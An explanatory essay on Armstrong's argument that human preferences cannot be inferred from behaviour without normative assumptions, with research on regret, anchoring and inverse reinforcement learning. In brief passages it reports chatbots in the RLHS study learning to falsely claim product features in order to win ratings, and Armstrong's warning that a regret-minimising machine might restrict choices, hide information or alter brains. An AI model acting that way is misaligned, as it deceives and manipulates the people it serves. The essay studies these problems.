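# Stuart Armstrong's normative assumptions: regret, answers, emotions and narratives as evidence of human preferences

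## Why behaviour alone cannot show what a person wants

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what a person is trying to achieve from what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this field and a closely related one in economics. They find that analysts in both start by assuming that people choose rationally, then ask what they must have wanted. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that an analyst who drops this assumption can infer nothing about wants from behaviour without adding what he called normative assumptions. These link behaviour to wants, and no amount of observation could establish them. He went on to propose several, which treat regret, stated answers, emotions and the stories people tell about themselves as evidence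 of what they value.

The difficulty appears even in a machine far simpler than a person. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes an agent that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), while an outsider controls a third button, X. The agent's complete algorithm is to keep pressing B(0) until the outsider presses X, then switch to B(1), and switch again each time the outsider presses X, until it shuts off after a large number of turns.

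A reward function, written R, scores states or actions and represents what an agent wants. Armstrong offers three that are consistent with every press the agent will ever make. R(0) rewards each press of B(0), and on this reading X overrides the agent, much as coercive brain surgery would. R(1) rewards each press of B(1), so X frees the agent from something like tiresome social obligations. R(2) rewards B(0) after an even number of presses of X and B(1) after an odd number, so the agent is always perfectly rational and X only changes what it enjoys.

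One reader asked what the values of a retractable pen are, and suggested that the framework does not apply to such things. Armstrong replied that many human values, at least those people have not examined much, behave like this agent in that random considerations sway them and it is unclear whether those considerations should count. He meant the agent as an illustration, and the argument itself rests on a theorem.

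### Planners, rewards and the theorem

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function (R) and a planner (p). The planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy (π), which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible if together they produce the policy the person actually follows, that is, if p(R) = π.

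*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would say the planner is at fault because the student misjudged how long writing takes. But the student would behave in exactly the same way if their reward function favoured losing sleep over a deadline and then missing it.

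The theorem generalises the example of the student. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner outputs π whatever reward function it receives, which proves the theorem.

Collecting more data does not help, because the theorem already grants the observer perfect knowledge of π. Such an observer can predict every action, and all compatible pairs predict the same actions. (Armstrong sets aside the wiring of the brain, which might tell an observer more, though only with further assumptions about what the wiring means, as a poker example in the same paper brings out.)

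Specialists knew of other, milder ambiguities in inferring rewards. Doubling every score in a reward function doesn't change which options it ranks higher. Even when the planner is known, behaviour in one environment doesn't fully determine the reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour stays the same if one adds to the reward any term of the form Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)], where Φ assigns a number to each state, s′ is the next state and β discounts the future. Watching the agent in enough different environments can remove much of this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity that comes from not knowing the planner.

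The observer needs the likelihood of the policy given a reward function, P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p. This sum cannot be computed without a prior P(p) over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. They also use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals to show how badly an assistant could do. A policy's formal regret is the value it loses compared with the best available policy. For any policy the assistant adopts, there is some reward function under which its formal regret is at least half of the worst possible. The assistant cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the person's behaviour.

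### Why simplicity does not help

None of this would worry a working scientist much. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and people pick the simple one. A simplicity prior, a starting preference for explanations with shorter descriptions, is the formal version of that habit, and it defeats most impossibility results of this kind. Armstrong at first thought it might work here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of a description by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the thing in question, and then build three pairs that no one would accept as an account of a human being:

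- An indifferent planner with zero reward, (p_π, 0). The planner outputs π regardless, and the person wants nothing at all.
- A greedy planner with a reward for whatever the person does, (p_g, R_π). The reward R_π gives 1 to the action that π prescribes in each state and 0 to every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The double negative of that, (−p_g, −R_π). The person hates everything he or she does, and always picks the most hated option.

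All three degenerate pairs are about as short as the policy π itself. Applying any compatible pair's planner to its reward yields π, and that takes a line of code, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Given a program for π, each degenerate pair needs only a few more symbols. The first adds a zero reward, the second adds a loop that checks which action π would choose, and the third adds the same loop and flips two signs. All three are therefore within a small constant of the minimum length for a compatible pair.

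The sign flip also works on a sensible pair. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) is compatible, (−p, −R) is too, and describing it takes two extra minus signs. An assistant that settled on (−p, −R) would predict the person's behaviour perfectly but work towards the opposite of what the person wants.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent pair remains as simple as before when running time counts as well as program length, and that the other two pairs do too if planners may read the reward function's source code. Requiring the planner and reward to share the complexity evenly would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half could still meet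 that requirement.

The theorem and the compatibility of the pairs follow by direct calculation. The claims about length are proved for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. However, someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character 0, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann present the remaining step, that the sensible pair is substantially longer than the degenerate ones, as a conjecture.

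Their case for it is qualitative. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions on which human judges disagree. American and Indian subjects explain the same behaviour differently, people given a famous puzzle about risky choices differ over which answer is rational, and some of them change their minds after hearing an argument. People have also thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour. Armstrong later summarised the case in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, which argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy does, so the extra information has to come from something other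 than the policy.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected to this step in 2019, writing that the argument works just as well against physics. Physicists explain events by laws acting on initial conditions, and one can build degenerate pairs there too, such as an empty starting state with a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics. He also pointed out that the qualitative arguments show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy, as they needed to. The shortest program that generates a person's behaviour may do so by using the person's actual wants and planning. In that case, the degenerate pairs contain the sensible one and are slightly longer.

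Armstrong answered that a sensible pair also generates a detailed map of where the person goes wrong, while the degenerate pairs generate a trivial one. Nobody, he said, has found a simple way to compute the detailed map from the policy. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what Armstrong needed to prove. He seems to be right about the conjecture, which remains open, though he suspects for other reasons that Occam's razor is not enough. His objection is weaker against the mirror pair. Code that minimises a function is no longer or less natural than code that maximises one, so a preference for short programs gives only a weak reason, dependent on the programmer's conventions, to choose a person's values over their negation.

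### What a normative assumption is

People nevertheless constantly judge one another's wants and lapses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that humans must share some priors beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong's post *Normative assumptions* defines a normative assumption as one that distinguishes between two compatible pairs, (p, R) and (p′, R′), that lead to the same policy.

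A normative assumption can take either of two forms. Suppose that after some observation the ordinary rules of probability assign α to the first pair and α′ to the second. Both pairs predicted the observation equally well, so it leaves the ratio of α to α′ unchanged. The assumption can be an extra update that shifts this ratio after a certain kind of observation, such as an expression of regret, or a changed prior that gives the two pairs different odds from the outset. The results are equivalent, but Armstrong keeps both forms because sometimes only one of them is practical to compute.

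Armstrong argues that because observation cannot support normative assumptions, they are part of the definition of a person's reward function, not a way to converge on an existing true reward. According to *Normative assumptions*, a good assumption is one that yields a definition of human reward that we judge to be good. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong extends this to preferences in general. On his account, people choose to interpret an agent as having a certain preference, and this interpretation feels like a fact about the world only because humans instinctively interpret each other in much the same way.

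A commenter on the regret post objected that this presupposes moral anti-realism, the view that there are no facts about value independent of what people think or decide. A realist could accept all the mathematics and read the assumptions as fallible guesses about something real. Another commenter, on the button post, made a similar objection on logical grounds, that a claim can be true or false even if no one can prove it. A reply in that thread said that values nobody can ever know are, in practice, much the same as values that do not exist.

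The objection seems correct, because the theorem is about what behaviour can reveal, not whether there is a fact about what a person wants. But this helps a realist little, since someone building an assistant still has to choose assumptions that behaviour cannot check. The difference is that a realist can call a bad choice false, while Armstrong can only call it a definition that people would reject.

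### Whether a few obvious constraints are enough

The 2018 repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* led to a long exchange with a critic who thought the result was overblown. The critic agreed that inference needs assumptions but argued that plenty of natural ones are available. As an example, the critic described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. They argued that this one example was enough to rule out the anti-rational readings, in which they wanted to stab themselves, and probably also the indifferent reading, in which they had no preference.

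Armstrong agreed that rejecting any particular reward function is easy and takes at most one bit of information. But very many reward functions are simpler than the sensible one, and by the time enough examples have excluded them all, the programmer has in effect written the sensible one by hand. The critic replied that each test excludes a great many reward functions at once. Armstrong still doubted that simple constraints would be enough. He wanted to see them spelled out, and suspected that they would look trickier the more explicit they became. The critic then proposed a rule for scoring a pair of planner and reward against a set of things people did and things they refrained from doing. A pair scores higher if the planner's output predicts that set well, if the reward alone predicts it well, if the planner is simple, and if the reward is simple. The first and last criteria carry most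 of the weight.

The rule confirms Armstrong's suspicion. The indifferent planner with zero reward predicts every action perfectly and has the simplest possible reward, so it gets the top score on both heavily weighted terms. If the other two terms are weighted heavily instead, the greedy planner scores very well, because its reward is a list of what people do. Some weights in between may give sensible results, but finding them requires already knowing which results are sensible.

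Another reader of Armstrong's posts suggested a prior over planners, based on how much reward each planner earns on average across randomly drawn reward functions, with simple functions favoured. Planners that earn more get higher probability. The rationale is evolutionary, since planners that usually get what they aim for are more likely to exist. This prior gives low probability to the indifferent planner, which ignores its reward, and to the anti-rational planners, which do even worse. But it gives the highest probability to the perfectly rational planner, which also fits the student's behaviour when paired with a reward function on which the student meant to miss the deadline. To recover ordinary human error, one would have to specify how far human planners fall short of perfect rationality, and in what ways.

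Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn the planner from data. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One demonstrator was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness, overconfidence, or giving in to a nearby temptation, and the other six were noisy versions of these. Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They scored an inferred reward function by letting a perfect planner act on it and measuring what share of the maximum true reward the planner collected.

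Both of their learning methods assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, but each also needed either known rewards or a further assumption. The first got the true rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for the other 1,000, averaging 89.5 per cent. The second got no rewards, but started from a neural network trained to imitate an optimal agent, on the assumption that people are close to rational. It averaged 86.4 per cent, but only 2.6 per cent when the researchers removed that starting point. Simply assuming a noisily rational demonstrator gave 79.7 per cent, and assuming an optimal one gave 67.0 per cent.

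When the demonstrator was optimal, that last version predicted actions in new grids better than the version with the starting point, at 72.4 per cent accuracy against 63.6, but recovered almost none of the reward. It had found a planner and a reward that together fit the behaviour, or nearly did, but the reward was wrong. This directly demonstrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

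When the demonstrator was optimal, the learned planners scored roughly 87 per cent, while an exact model of that demonstrator scored 98.1 per cent. The same exact model scored only 8.7 per cent when the demonstrator was noisy. Shah and colleagues concluded that for the foreseeable future agents would need both learning and built-in knowledge of human biases. Their demonstrators were all simulated, so the results are only weak evidence of how well these methods would work on people.

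### Results since 2024

Later research has not overturned the theorem but has worked out what happens under particular assumptions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions for how wrong several popular models of the planner can be before the inferred reward is wrong too, and concludes that no one will realistically eliminate the problem outside very narrow domains. The failure can go unnoticed because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, a method with the wrong model of the agent still returns a well-defined reward function, which need not be the agent's own.

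Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still finding out what he or she likes. If the observer assumes only that the person's average formal regret shrinks to zero over time, the observer can hope to recover only the best action. For any method of estimating the full reward function, there is some such learner for whom the errors never die away. Guarantees on the estimate become possible if the observer assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing each option with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated value, and that those estimates converge on the truth. How often someone picks the second-best film then reveals how much they like it, because the observer has assumed in advance how mistakes relate to preferences.

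Training language models on human ratings relies on an assumption of the same kind, usually with one fixed number for how rational the raters are. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying that number by response to give less weight to ratings that probably reflect a bias, though a person or another model must still identify those ratings.

The best scores now come from inferring rewards without a model of the planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the reward is already known. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it came close to the best possible score for every kind of demonstrator. In a simulated robot task, the demonstrations were only gestures towards the place where an object should go, but with the inferred rewards the robot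 still got 82 per cent of the way to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent with the true rewards. However, the method requires the behaviour it is used on to be of the same kind as the behaviour in training, and the training examples must be labelled with the correct rewards. Schwarzer and colleagues took these labels from the simulator. There is no such simulator for a human life, so whoever writes the labels has to decide what the person wanted.

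## Regret as evidence of what a person wanted

When people regret something, they label their own behaviour without being prompted. The first normative assumption Armstrong proposes in *Normative assumptions* is that "feelings and expressions of regret encode true reward information". Under this assumption, if someone regrets an outcome, their reward function ranks some alternative above it, so an observer can discard every planner-reward pair whose reward function lacks this ranking.

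Regret here means the regret a person feels and expresses. An observer can hear it before knowing the person's reward function, so it might help the observer infer that function. Formal regret can't be used this way, because nobody can calculate it without already having the reward function. The two kinds of regret can also differ. Someone who takes a good bet and loses may regret it bitterly although their formal regret is zero, and someone who never learns what they missed may feel nothing although their formal regret is high.

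Psychologists also separate regret from disappointment. According to *Understanding Others' Regret*, a brain-imaging study, people feel regret only when they feel responsible for a decision and compare its result with a better one that a rejected option would have given them. If rain ruins a picnic, the guests are disappointed, but the person who chose the picnic over the cinema may regret it. Armstrong uses "regret" for both feelings. Disappointment is evidence only about which outcome a person prefers, while regret also includes the person's opinion that they chose badly, which is evidence about the planner.

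### The sword and the iPhone

In Armstrong's example, a person has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a sword (s) and otherwise receives an iPhone (i). Chance picks the gift, so any unhappiness is strictly disappointment. Afterwards the person says either "I'm happy with my gift" (h) or "I'm unhappy with my gift" (~h). The person's reward function, R(α, β, γ, δ), adds up four terms, each with a constant coefficient that can be negative:

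- αR(s−i), where α is how much more the person values getting the sword than getting the iPhone.
- βR(h−~h), where β is how much the person likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift. The words count here only as acts, with no meaning of their own.
- γR(h−~h | s), where γ is the extra liking for saying "happy" when the gift is the sword.
- δR(h−~h | i), where δ is the extra liking for saying "happy" when the gift is the iPhone.

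A reader who tried to derive Armstrong's result got stuck because the R terms looked like further unknowns. Armstrong replied that he thought of them as normalised to 1 or 0, so only the coefficients determine the weights. Saying "happy" instead of "unhappy" is then worth β + γ to someone with the sword and β + δ to someone with the iPhone.

Suppose the person says "happy" after getting the sword and "unhappy" after getting the iPhone. Armstrong considers only two planners, a fully rational one (p) and a fully anti-rational one (−p), which always picks the worst option. A rational person says "happy" about the sword only if β + γ ≥ 0, and "unhappy" about the iPhone only if β + δ ≤ 0, so γ ≥ −β ≥ δ. For an anti-rational person, both inequalities reverse, so γ ≤ −β ≤ δ.

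With β = 0, γ = 1 and δ = −1, a rational person would gain 1 by claiming to be happy with the sword and lose 1 by claiming to be happy with the iPhone, so they make the remarks in the example. An anti-rational person with γ = −1 and δ = 1 makes the same remarks, because they choose the worse of the two available options each time.

None of this involves α. The person's only decision is what to say, and the sword is worth the same whichever remark follows, so α could be 100 or −100. At −100 the rational person longs for the iPhone but enjoys claiming the opposite. The regret assumption rules this out. The person complains about the iPhone and not about the sword, so α ≥ 0. (Armstrong writes the condition this way, but his prose has the person valuing the sword more, which would be α > 0. The stricter version is better, because someone with all four coefficients at zero, who wants nothing at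 all, satisfies every inequality above.)

Two families of pairs remain:

- (p, R) with γ ≥ −β ≥ δ and α ≥ 0
- (−p, R) with γ ≤ −β ≤ δ and α ≥ 0

The assumption does not rule out the anti-rational person, who wants the sword, also wants to lie about wanting it, and fails at the lie every time. It fixes only α, so γ and δ can still take whatever signs are consistent with an anti-rational planner.

The assumption does rule out the exact negation of the person's values, which simplicity could not do. Reversing the planner and all four coefficients turns an α of 100 into −100, which the assumption forbids. In all the remaining pairs, the person likes the sword at least as much as the iPhone, but the pairs differ on what the person wants to say. An assistant that relied on the anti-rational version might therefore help someone who was delighted with a sword write a letter of complaint.

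### Letting the person act

Armstrong next lets the person do things that raise or lower the chance of getting the sword. Someone who tries to get it and then claims to have wanted it looks rational, and someone who avoids it and then claims to have wanted it looks anti-rational. But a person could be rational in acting and anti-rational in speaking, or the reverse, which makes four planners. For a person who wants the sword and says so, they work out as follows:

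| Acting | Speaking | What the person does | What the person means to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Rational | Seeks the sword | The truth, and succeeds |
| Rational | Anti-rational | Seeks the sword | A lie, and fails |
| Anti-rational | Rational | Avoids the sword | The truth, and succeeds |
| Anti-rational | Anti-rational | Avoids the sword | A lie, and fails |

If the person seeks the sword, only the two planners that act rationally remain. They predict the same behaviour, so observation cannot separate them, but a simplicity prior now can. A planner that is rational throughout has a shorter description than one that needs a rule for telling actions from remarks and then reverses the remarks. Varying the experiment helps because the rule has to classify each new case, such as a written complaint or a returned present, as an action or a remark. If regret is always accurate and the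 person's actions keep matching it, the person is most likely rational.

The method works less well for people who act against their own wishes, though their regrets would be the most useful. Suppose someone scrolls through their phone every night and regrets it every morning. The sensible description is that they act against their wishes but report their regret honestly. However, a planner that is anti-rational in everything fits equally well and is shorter to describe, so a simplicity prior favors the explanation that the person is also trying to lie about the scrolling and failing. Observing the rest of their life would probably correct this, because they also catch trains and pay bills, and the shortest description that fits all of their behavior is then "rational except about the phone".

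### Where the assumption goes wrong

Armstrong says the assumption "kinda" gives a good definition of what people want. In one of his test cases, a person has just received a present from a beloved but formal relative. They have a high β, since they like saying "happy" whatever the gift. If β = 3, γ = 1 and δ = −1, claiming to be happy is worth 4 with the sword and 2 with the iPhone, so they claim it either way. An observer who took both remarks at face value would conclude that the person doesn't care which gift they get, even though they may care a great deal.

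A commenter imagined a "hyperregret disorder", in which a person regrets every choice. Such a person would regret choosing either the sword or the iPhone. Each regret implies that the other option was better, so the regrets don't show which one the person prefers.

An observer could ignore regret when the speaker is being polite, is talking about something else, or regrets everything, but each exception makes the description longer, and simplicity was useful only because the sensible description was short. Exceptions can also make any reward function fit the person's stated regrets. An observer who is convinced that the person secretly wants the iPhone need only add that this person's remarks about swords do not count. To judge which exceptions are justified, the observer must already know which regrets are mistaken, which requires solving the original problem of separating biases from values.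 Armstrong thinks that "stated regret is often correct" is still somewhat useful alongside a simplicity prior, but that getting more from it requires a much better understanding of regret.

He also warns that a machine relying on this assumption alone might simply minimise regret. It could give people fewer choices, or hide what the rejected options would have brought. It could even intervene in the brain, and if it only counted regrets, it would count the reduction as an improvement in people's lives. In *Modulating OFC Activity With tDCS Alters Regret About Human Decision-Making* (2021), Yu, Lu and colleagues placed electrodes on the foreheads of 109 volunteers and gave them either 20 minutes of weak current or a sham treatment. The volunteers then played six gambles, saw each time what the other option would have paid, and rated their regret from 0 to 10. Although everyone faced the same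 gambles, ratings averaged about 5.0 after the sham and 2.7 after current with the positive electrode on the left.

### Asking people which regrets are genuine

Armstrong suggests two ways to learn when regret is reliable. One is to ask people whether regret expressed in a given situation, by them or by others, is likely to be genuine. If the observer assumes their answers are correct, people can explain that thanking a formal relative doesn't count as evidence, so programmers don't have to write such exceptions themselves. This method uses one kind of testimony to support another, and research on regret gives some reasons for caution.

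People are poor at predicting their own regret, sometimes overestimating it and sometimes underestimating it. In *Looking forward to looking backward*, Gilbert and colleagues (2004) asked subway riders how they would feel about missing a train. The riders overestimated how much more regret a near miss would cause than a clear miss. In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) found that students underestimated their regret in a game where they made two attempts at ranking household goods by price and chose one to enter for a $10 prize. Some learned, or imagined learning, that the attempt they had rejected was the correct one. Those who experienced this narrow loss marked their regret at an average of 146 on a 225-millimetre line, against 104 for those who imagined it. Gilbert and colleagues had given the losers in a similar game a consolation prize,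 which may have softened the loss. Fernandez-Duque and Landers left out 12 students who had experienced the narrow loss but doubted the set-up. Those students averaged 95, so leaving them out widened the gap.

More important for Armstrong, students who learned that both their attempts were wrong marked their regret at only 66, though they had presumably wanted the $10 just as much and had equally failed to get it. The strength of their regret depended on how close the better outcome seemed. Regret may therefore reveal which outcome a person prefers but not by how much. In the sword example, it may reveal the sign of α but not its size.

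What people regret may also depend on how long after the event they are asked. In 1994 Gilovich and Medvec asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats whether they most regretted something they had done or something they had failed to do. For the past week, 15 chose the inaction, and for their whole lives, 27 did. Richardson and Gilovich repeated the question with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (2023). Inactions made up 42 per cent of the biggest regrets from the last few days and 49 per cent of those from people's whole lives, a much smaller shift in the same direction.

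Gilovich and Medvec's explanation is that, over time, people romanticise what would have happened had they acted, and the worries that held them back seem less compelling. If so, an old regret may show that someone has forgotten why they held back, rather than that they wanted something else at the time. Neither experiment tests this directly, because the recent and lifelong regrets concerned different events. Following one decision over several years would be a better test.

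### Looking for regret in the body

Armstrong's other suggestion is to look for signs in the brain and body that accompany genuine regret. In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret* (2004), Camille, Coricelli and colleagues had people choose between two wheels of fortune that could win or lose them 50 or 200 units of money. The players were 18 healthy people, five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (a region just above the eyes), and three patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes. In some rounds they saw only the result of the wheel they had chosen, and in others the results of both.

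Healthy players felt bad about losing 50 if the other wheel had won 200, but roughly neutral if it had lost 200. Even winning 50 made them unhappy when the other wheel won more. Their skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with emotion, was higher when they saw what they had turned down. The three patients with damage outside the orbitofrontal cortex reacted similarly. The five with orbitofrontal damage were happier winning than losing, but the rejected wheel's result did not affect how they felt.

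This gives Armstrong's suggestion some support, since the healthy players' regrets were consistent with what they presumably wanted, which was more money, and sensors detected part of the reaction. But the orbitofrontal patients also preferred winning, so an observer who took their lack of regret for contentment would be wrong. The finding about the brain region rests on only five such patients and needs support from other studies. *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression*, a review, cites an imaging study in which activity in part of the same region rose as the forgone gain grew. Activity there also rose when people only anticipated regret, so a scan might not distinguish regret from the fear of it.

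On average, healthy players finished about 367 units ahead and patients with orbitofrontal damage finished 110 behind. Camille and colleagues attribute this difference to the healthy players' habit of anticipating regret. However, the experimenters had arranged for the wheel with the higher expected value to win less often. The patients chose by expected value, so they tended to lose. The earnings therefore do not show that people who feel regret generally choose better.

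Everyday sensors are a long way from detecting regret. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people an $80 smartwatch for a week and had them rate their regret after 1,445 social media sessions. The researchers then tried to use data recorded before each session to predict whether the person would regret it more than usual. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models using each person's phone data scored 0.732, and adding the watch raised this only to 0.740. The useful signals from the watch alone were steps and arm movements, not heart rate. The study tested prediction, though, and sensors might do better at detecting regret as it happens.

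A perfect detector could expose the polite recipient, who says one thing and feels another, but it wouldn't help with the person who regrets everything, because that person's regrets are all sincere.

### Reported regret in recent research

Ahmed and colleagues also provide some of the better evidence that regret tracks what people wanted. Spending longer than intended predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18, while the one for exceeding the intended time barely changed. They also cite *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), which analyzed 34,000 smartphone screenshots and similarly found that regret was highest when people strayed from what they had picked up the phone to do.

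The weakness is that participants reported their intention and their regret in the same survey, after the session. Someone who regrets watching half an hour of videos may wrongly remember planning to watch for five minutes. Stable differences between people accounted for about a fifth of the variation in regret, so when predicting regret, the researchers compared each rating with that person's median. This adjusts for people who tend to regret a lot, but not for someone who regrets everything equally.

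Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, had a firmer standard because they decided what their simulated shoppers wanted. They trained chatbots to advise these shoppers, each of whom was looking for a product with a particular feature. A purchase without that feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to the cheapest suitable one. When the shoppers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction while the score fell below zero, partly because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. When they rated it after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase, both satisfaction and the score rose. Language models played the shoppers in training, but the method also improved both measures in a study with human participants. This supports trusting the judgments people make once they know how things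 turned out, at least when what they want is as definite as a feature on a television.

People's wants are rarely so definite in ordinary conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it could lead users to act against their own values. They could not observe those values, so they mostly rated the potential for harm. They used regret as part of their evidence that harm had occurred. Some users had sent personal messages that Claude drafted and later told it "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. These users regretted a decision in the strict sense, since they objected to how they themselves had acted. But the researchers could examine only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message and didn't return to that conversation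 to say so.

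## Answers, emotions and narratives as evidence

Regret is only one way people express what they want, and in *Normative assumptions* Armstrong asks why an observer shouldn't also use everything else they say. The observer could ask people what they value, but people lie, mislead and leave things out, and even sincere people hold biased and inconsistent opinions about themselves.

Training a system to filter out bad answers, using a database of statements labelled as lies or half-truths, still relies on human answers, because each label is a person's answer about another answer. In Armstrong's example, a person says "I am not racist" and then adds that the previous statement was true. Anyone who doubts the first remark has the same reason to doubt the second. Hiring other people to do the labelling means using one group's biases to judge another's. This can help when the groups make different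 mistakes, but it won't catch a bias that everyone shares.

Armstrong calls the general version of this approach procedure P. It takes many statements about values, selected by some criteria, and many meta-answers, which are people's statements about how reliable their own or other people's answers are. It then applies machine learning to all of them with some regularisation, a penalty that keeps the system from fitting every oddity in the data. Armstrong treats normative assumptions as definitions, so he asks whether we would be comfortable with P as the definition of human values. He thinks it is not completely useless but "probably has some hideous edge case failures". People must answer that question too, so asking it doesn't escape the regress, but it does let them look at P's conclusions before they accept them.

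### Which differences matter

To improve on P, Armstrong looks at how people decide that something is a bias. Part of the standard is logical consistency, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. But Armstrong prefers cereal to curry most mornings and curry to cereal at every lunch, and nobody finds this irrational, because people accept that appetite and the time of day can change what someone wants. They call a change of choice irrational when they think it happened for a reason that shouldn't matter. Tests of consistency likewise compare choices in situations that the experimenter considers functionally identical. Armstrong concludes that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory about what doesn't matter, or shouldn't.

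An observer can conclude very little from logic without such a theory. Suppose someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, all within a minute. An observer who treats the three choices as made in the same situation sees a contradiction, but one who thinks the seconds between them matter sees only that the person's tastes changed twice. At one extreme, Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner has a separate reward for each state, so no behaviour could count as inconsistent. At the other, an observer who thinks no difference matters would have to call Armstrong's curry a mistake.

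### Three ways to shift a price

Armstrong's main example is anchoring bias, the tendency of an irrelevant number, seen beforehand, to shift what people will pay. He chose it because he has never heard anyone defend it as a real preference. He then imagines three versions:

- In a calm classroom, the person hears a random number before making an offer for a product.
- The seller insults or compliments the person before the offer.
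- The seller does the same, but the person knows that the whole exchange, including the offer, will go out to the world.

The last two are thought experiments. Armstrong would bet that people pay more after a compliment than after an insult, but he tested neither version.

Suppose the treatment in each version raises an offer for a box of chocolates from $10 to $15. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the extra $5 reflects a want or a mistake. Armstrong classes the shift as a bias when a random number causes it and as perfectly rational when the exchange is public. The private insult or compliment falls somewhere in between.

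Emotions and narratives explain this sorting. Experimenters design the classroom version to keep strong feelings out, and the number has no connection with anything the person cares about. The only genuine preference involved is for chocolates, so the change in price must be a bias. An insult arouses strong feelings and a broadcast adds the judgement of other people, and most people accept both as reasons to act differently.

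The private version is the best test of this explanation, because the chocolates and the consequences stay the same and only the feeling differs. A broadcast changes the consequences, since someone who overpays a seller who has just insulted them may lose other people's respect. An economist could then call the lower offer rational without mentioning narratives. Armstrong's hesitation about the private version matches ordinary opinion, which respects feelings but also excuses some angry actions as not what the person really wanted.

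### Narratives and quirks

Armstrong uses "narratives" to mean the stories people tell themselves about themselves and others. In these stories, people have a few complex emotions and preferences rather than many simple ones. The word "shame", for example, covers a wide range of situations, as do "joy" and "doubt", and as "honour" did when it was more popular. A small preference that has no place in these stories looks like a quirk or compulsion that a person could lose without changing who they are. One example would be a preference for paying prices close to the last number one heard.

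Together, narratives and emotions can rule out readings of a person's preferences that a simplicity prior could not. Narratives exclude the greedy planner because its list of wants is far too long for any human story. Emotions can exclude the indifferent and mirror-image readings if the observer assumes that joy marks something a person wants and shame something they want to avoid. Armstrong doesn't separate the roles of narratives and emotions this way, but his account needs both.

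The assumption works poorly for small attachments. Someone may care a lot about drinking from a particular chipped mug, and an assistant that classed this as a quirk might replace the mug with a better one.

### Anchoring in real experiments

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report a real experiment similar to the classroom version. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random draw could turn either answer into a real purchase, so they had good reason to be honest. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57 and 107 per cent more than the rest, depending on the product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers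 offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest.

Even so, more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball and the highly rated wine more than the lesser one. As with regret, the order of someone's preferences seems easier to recover than their strength.

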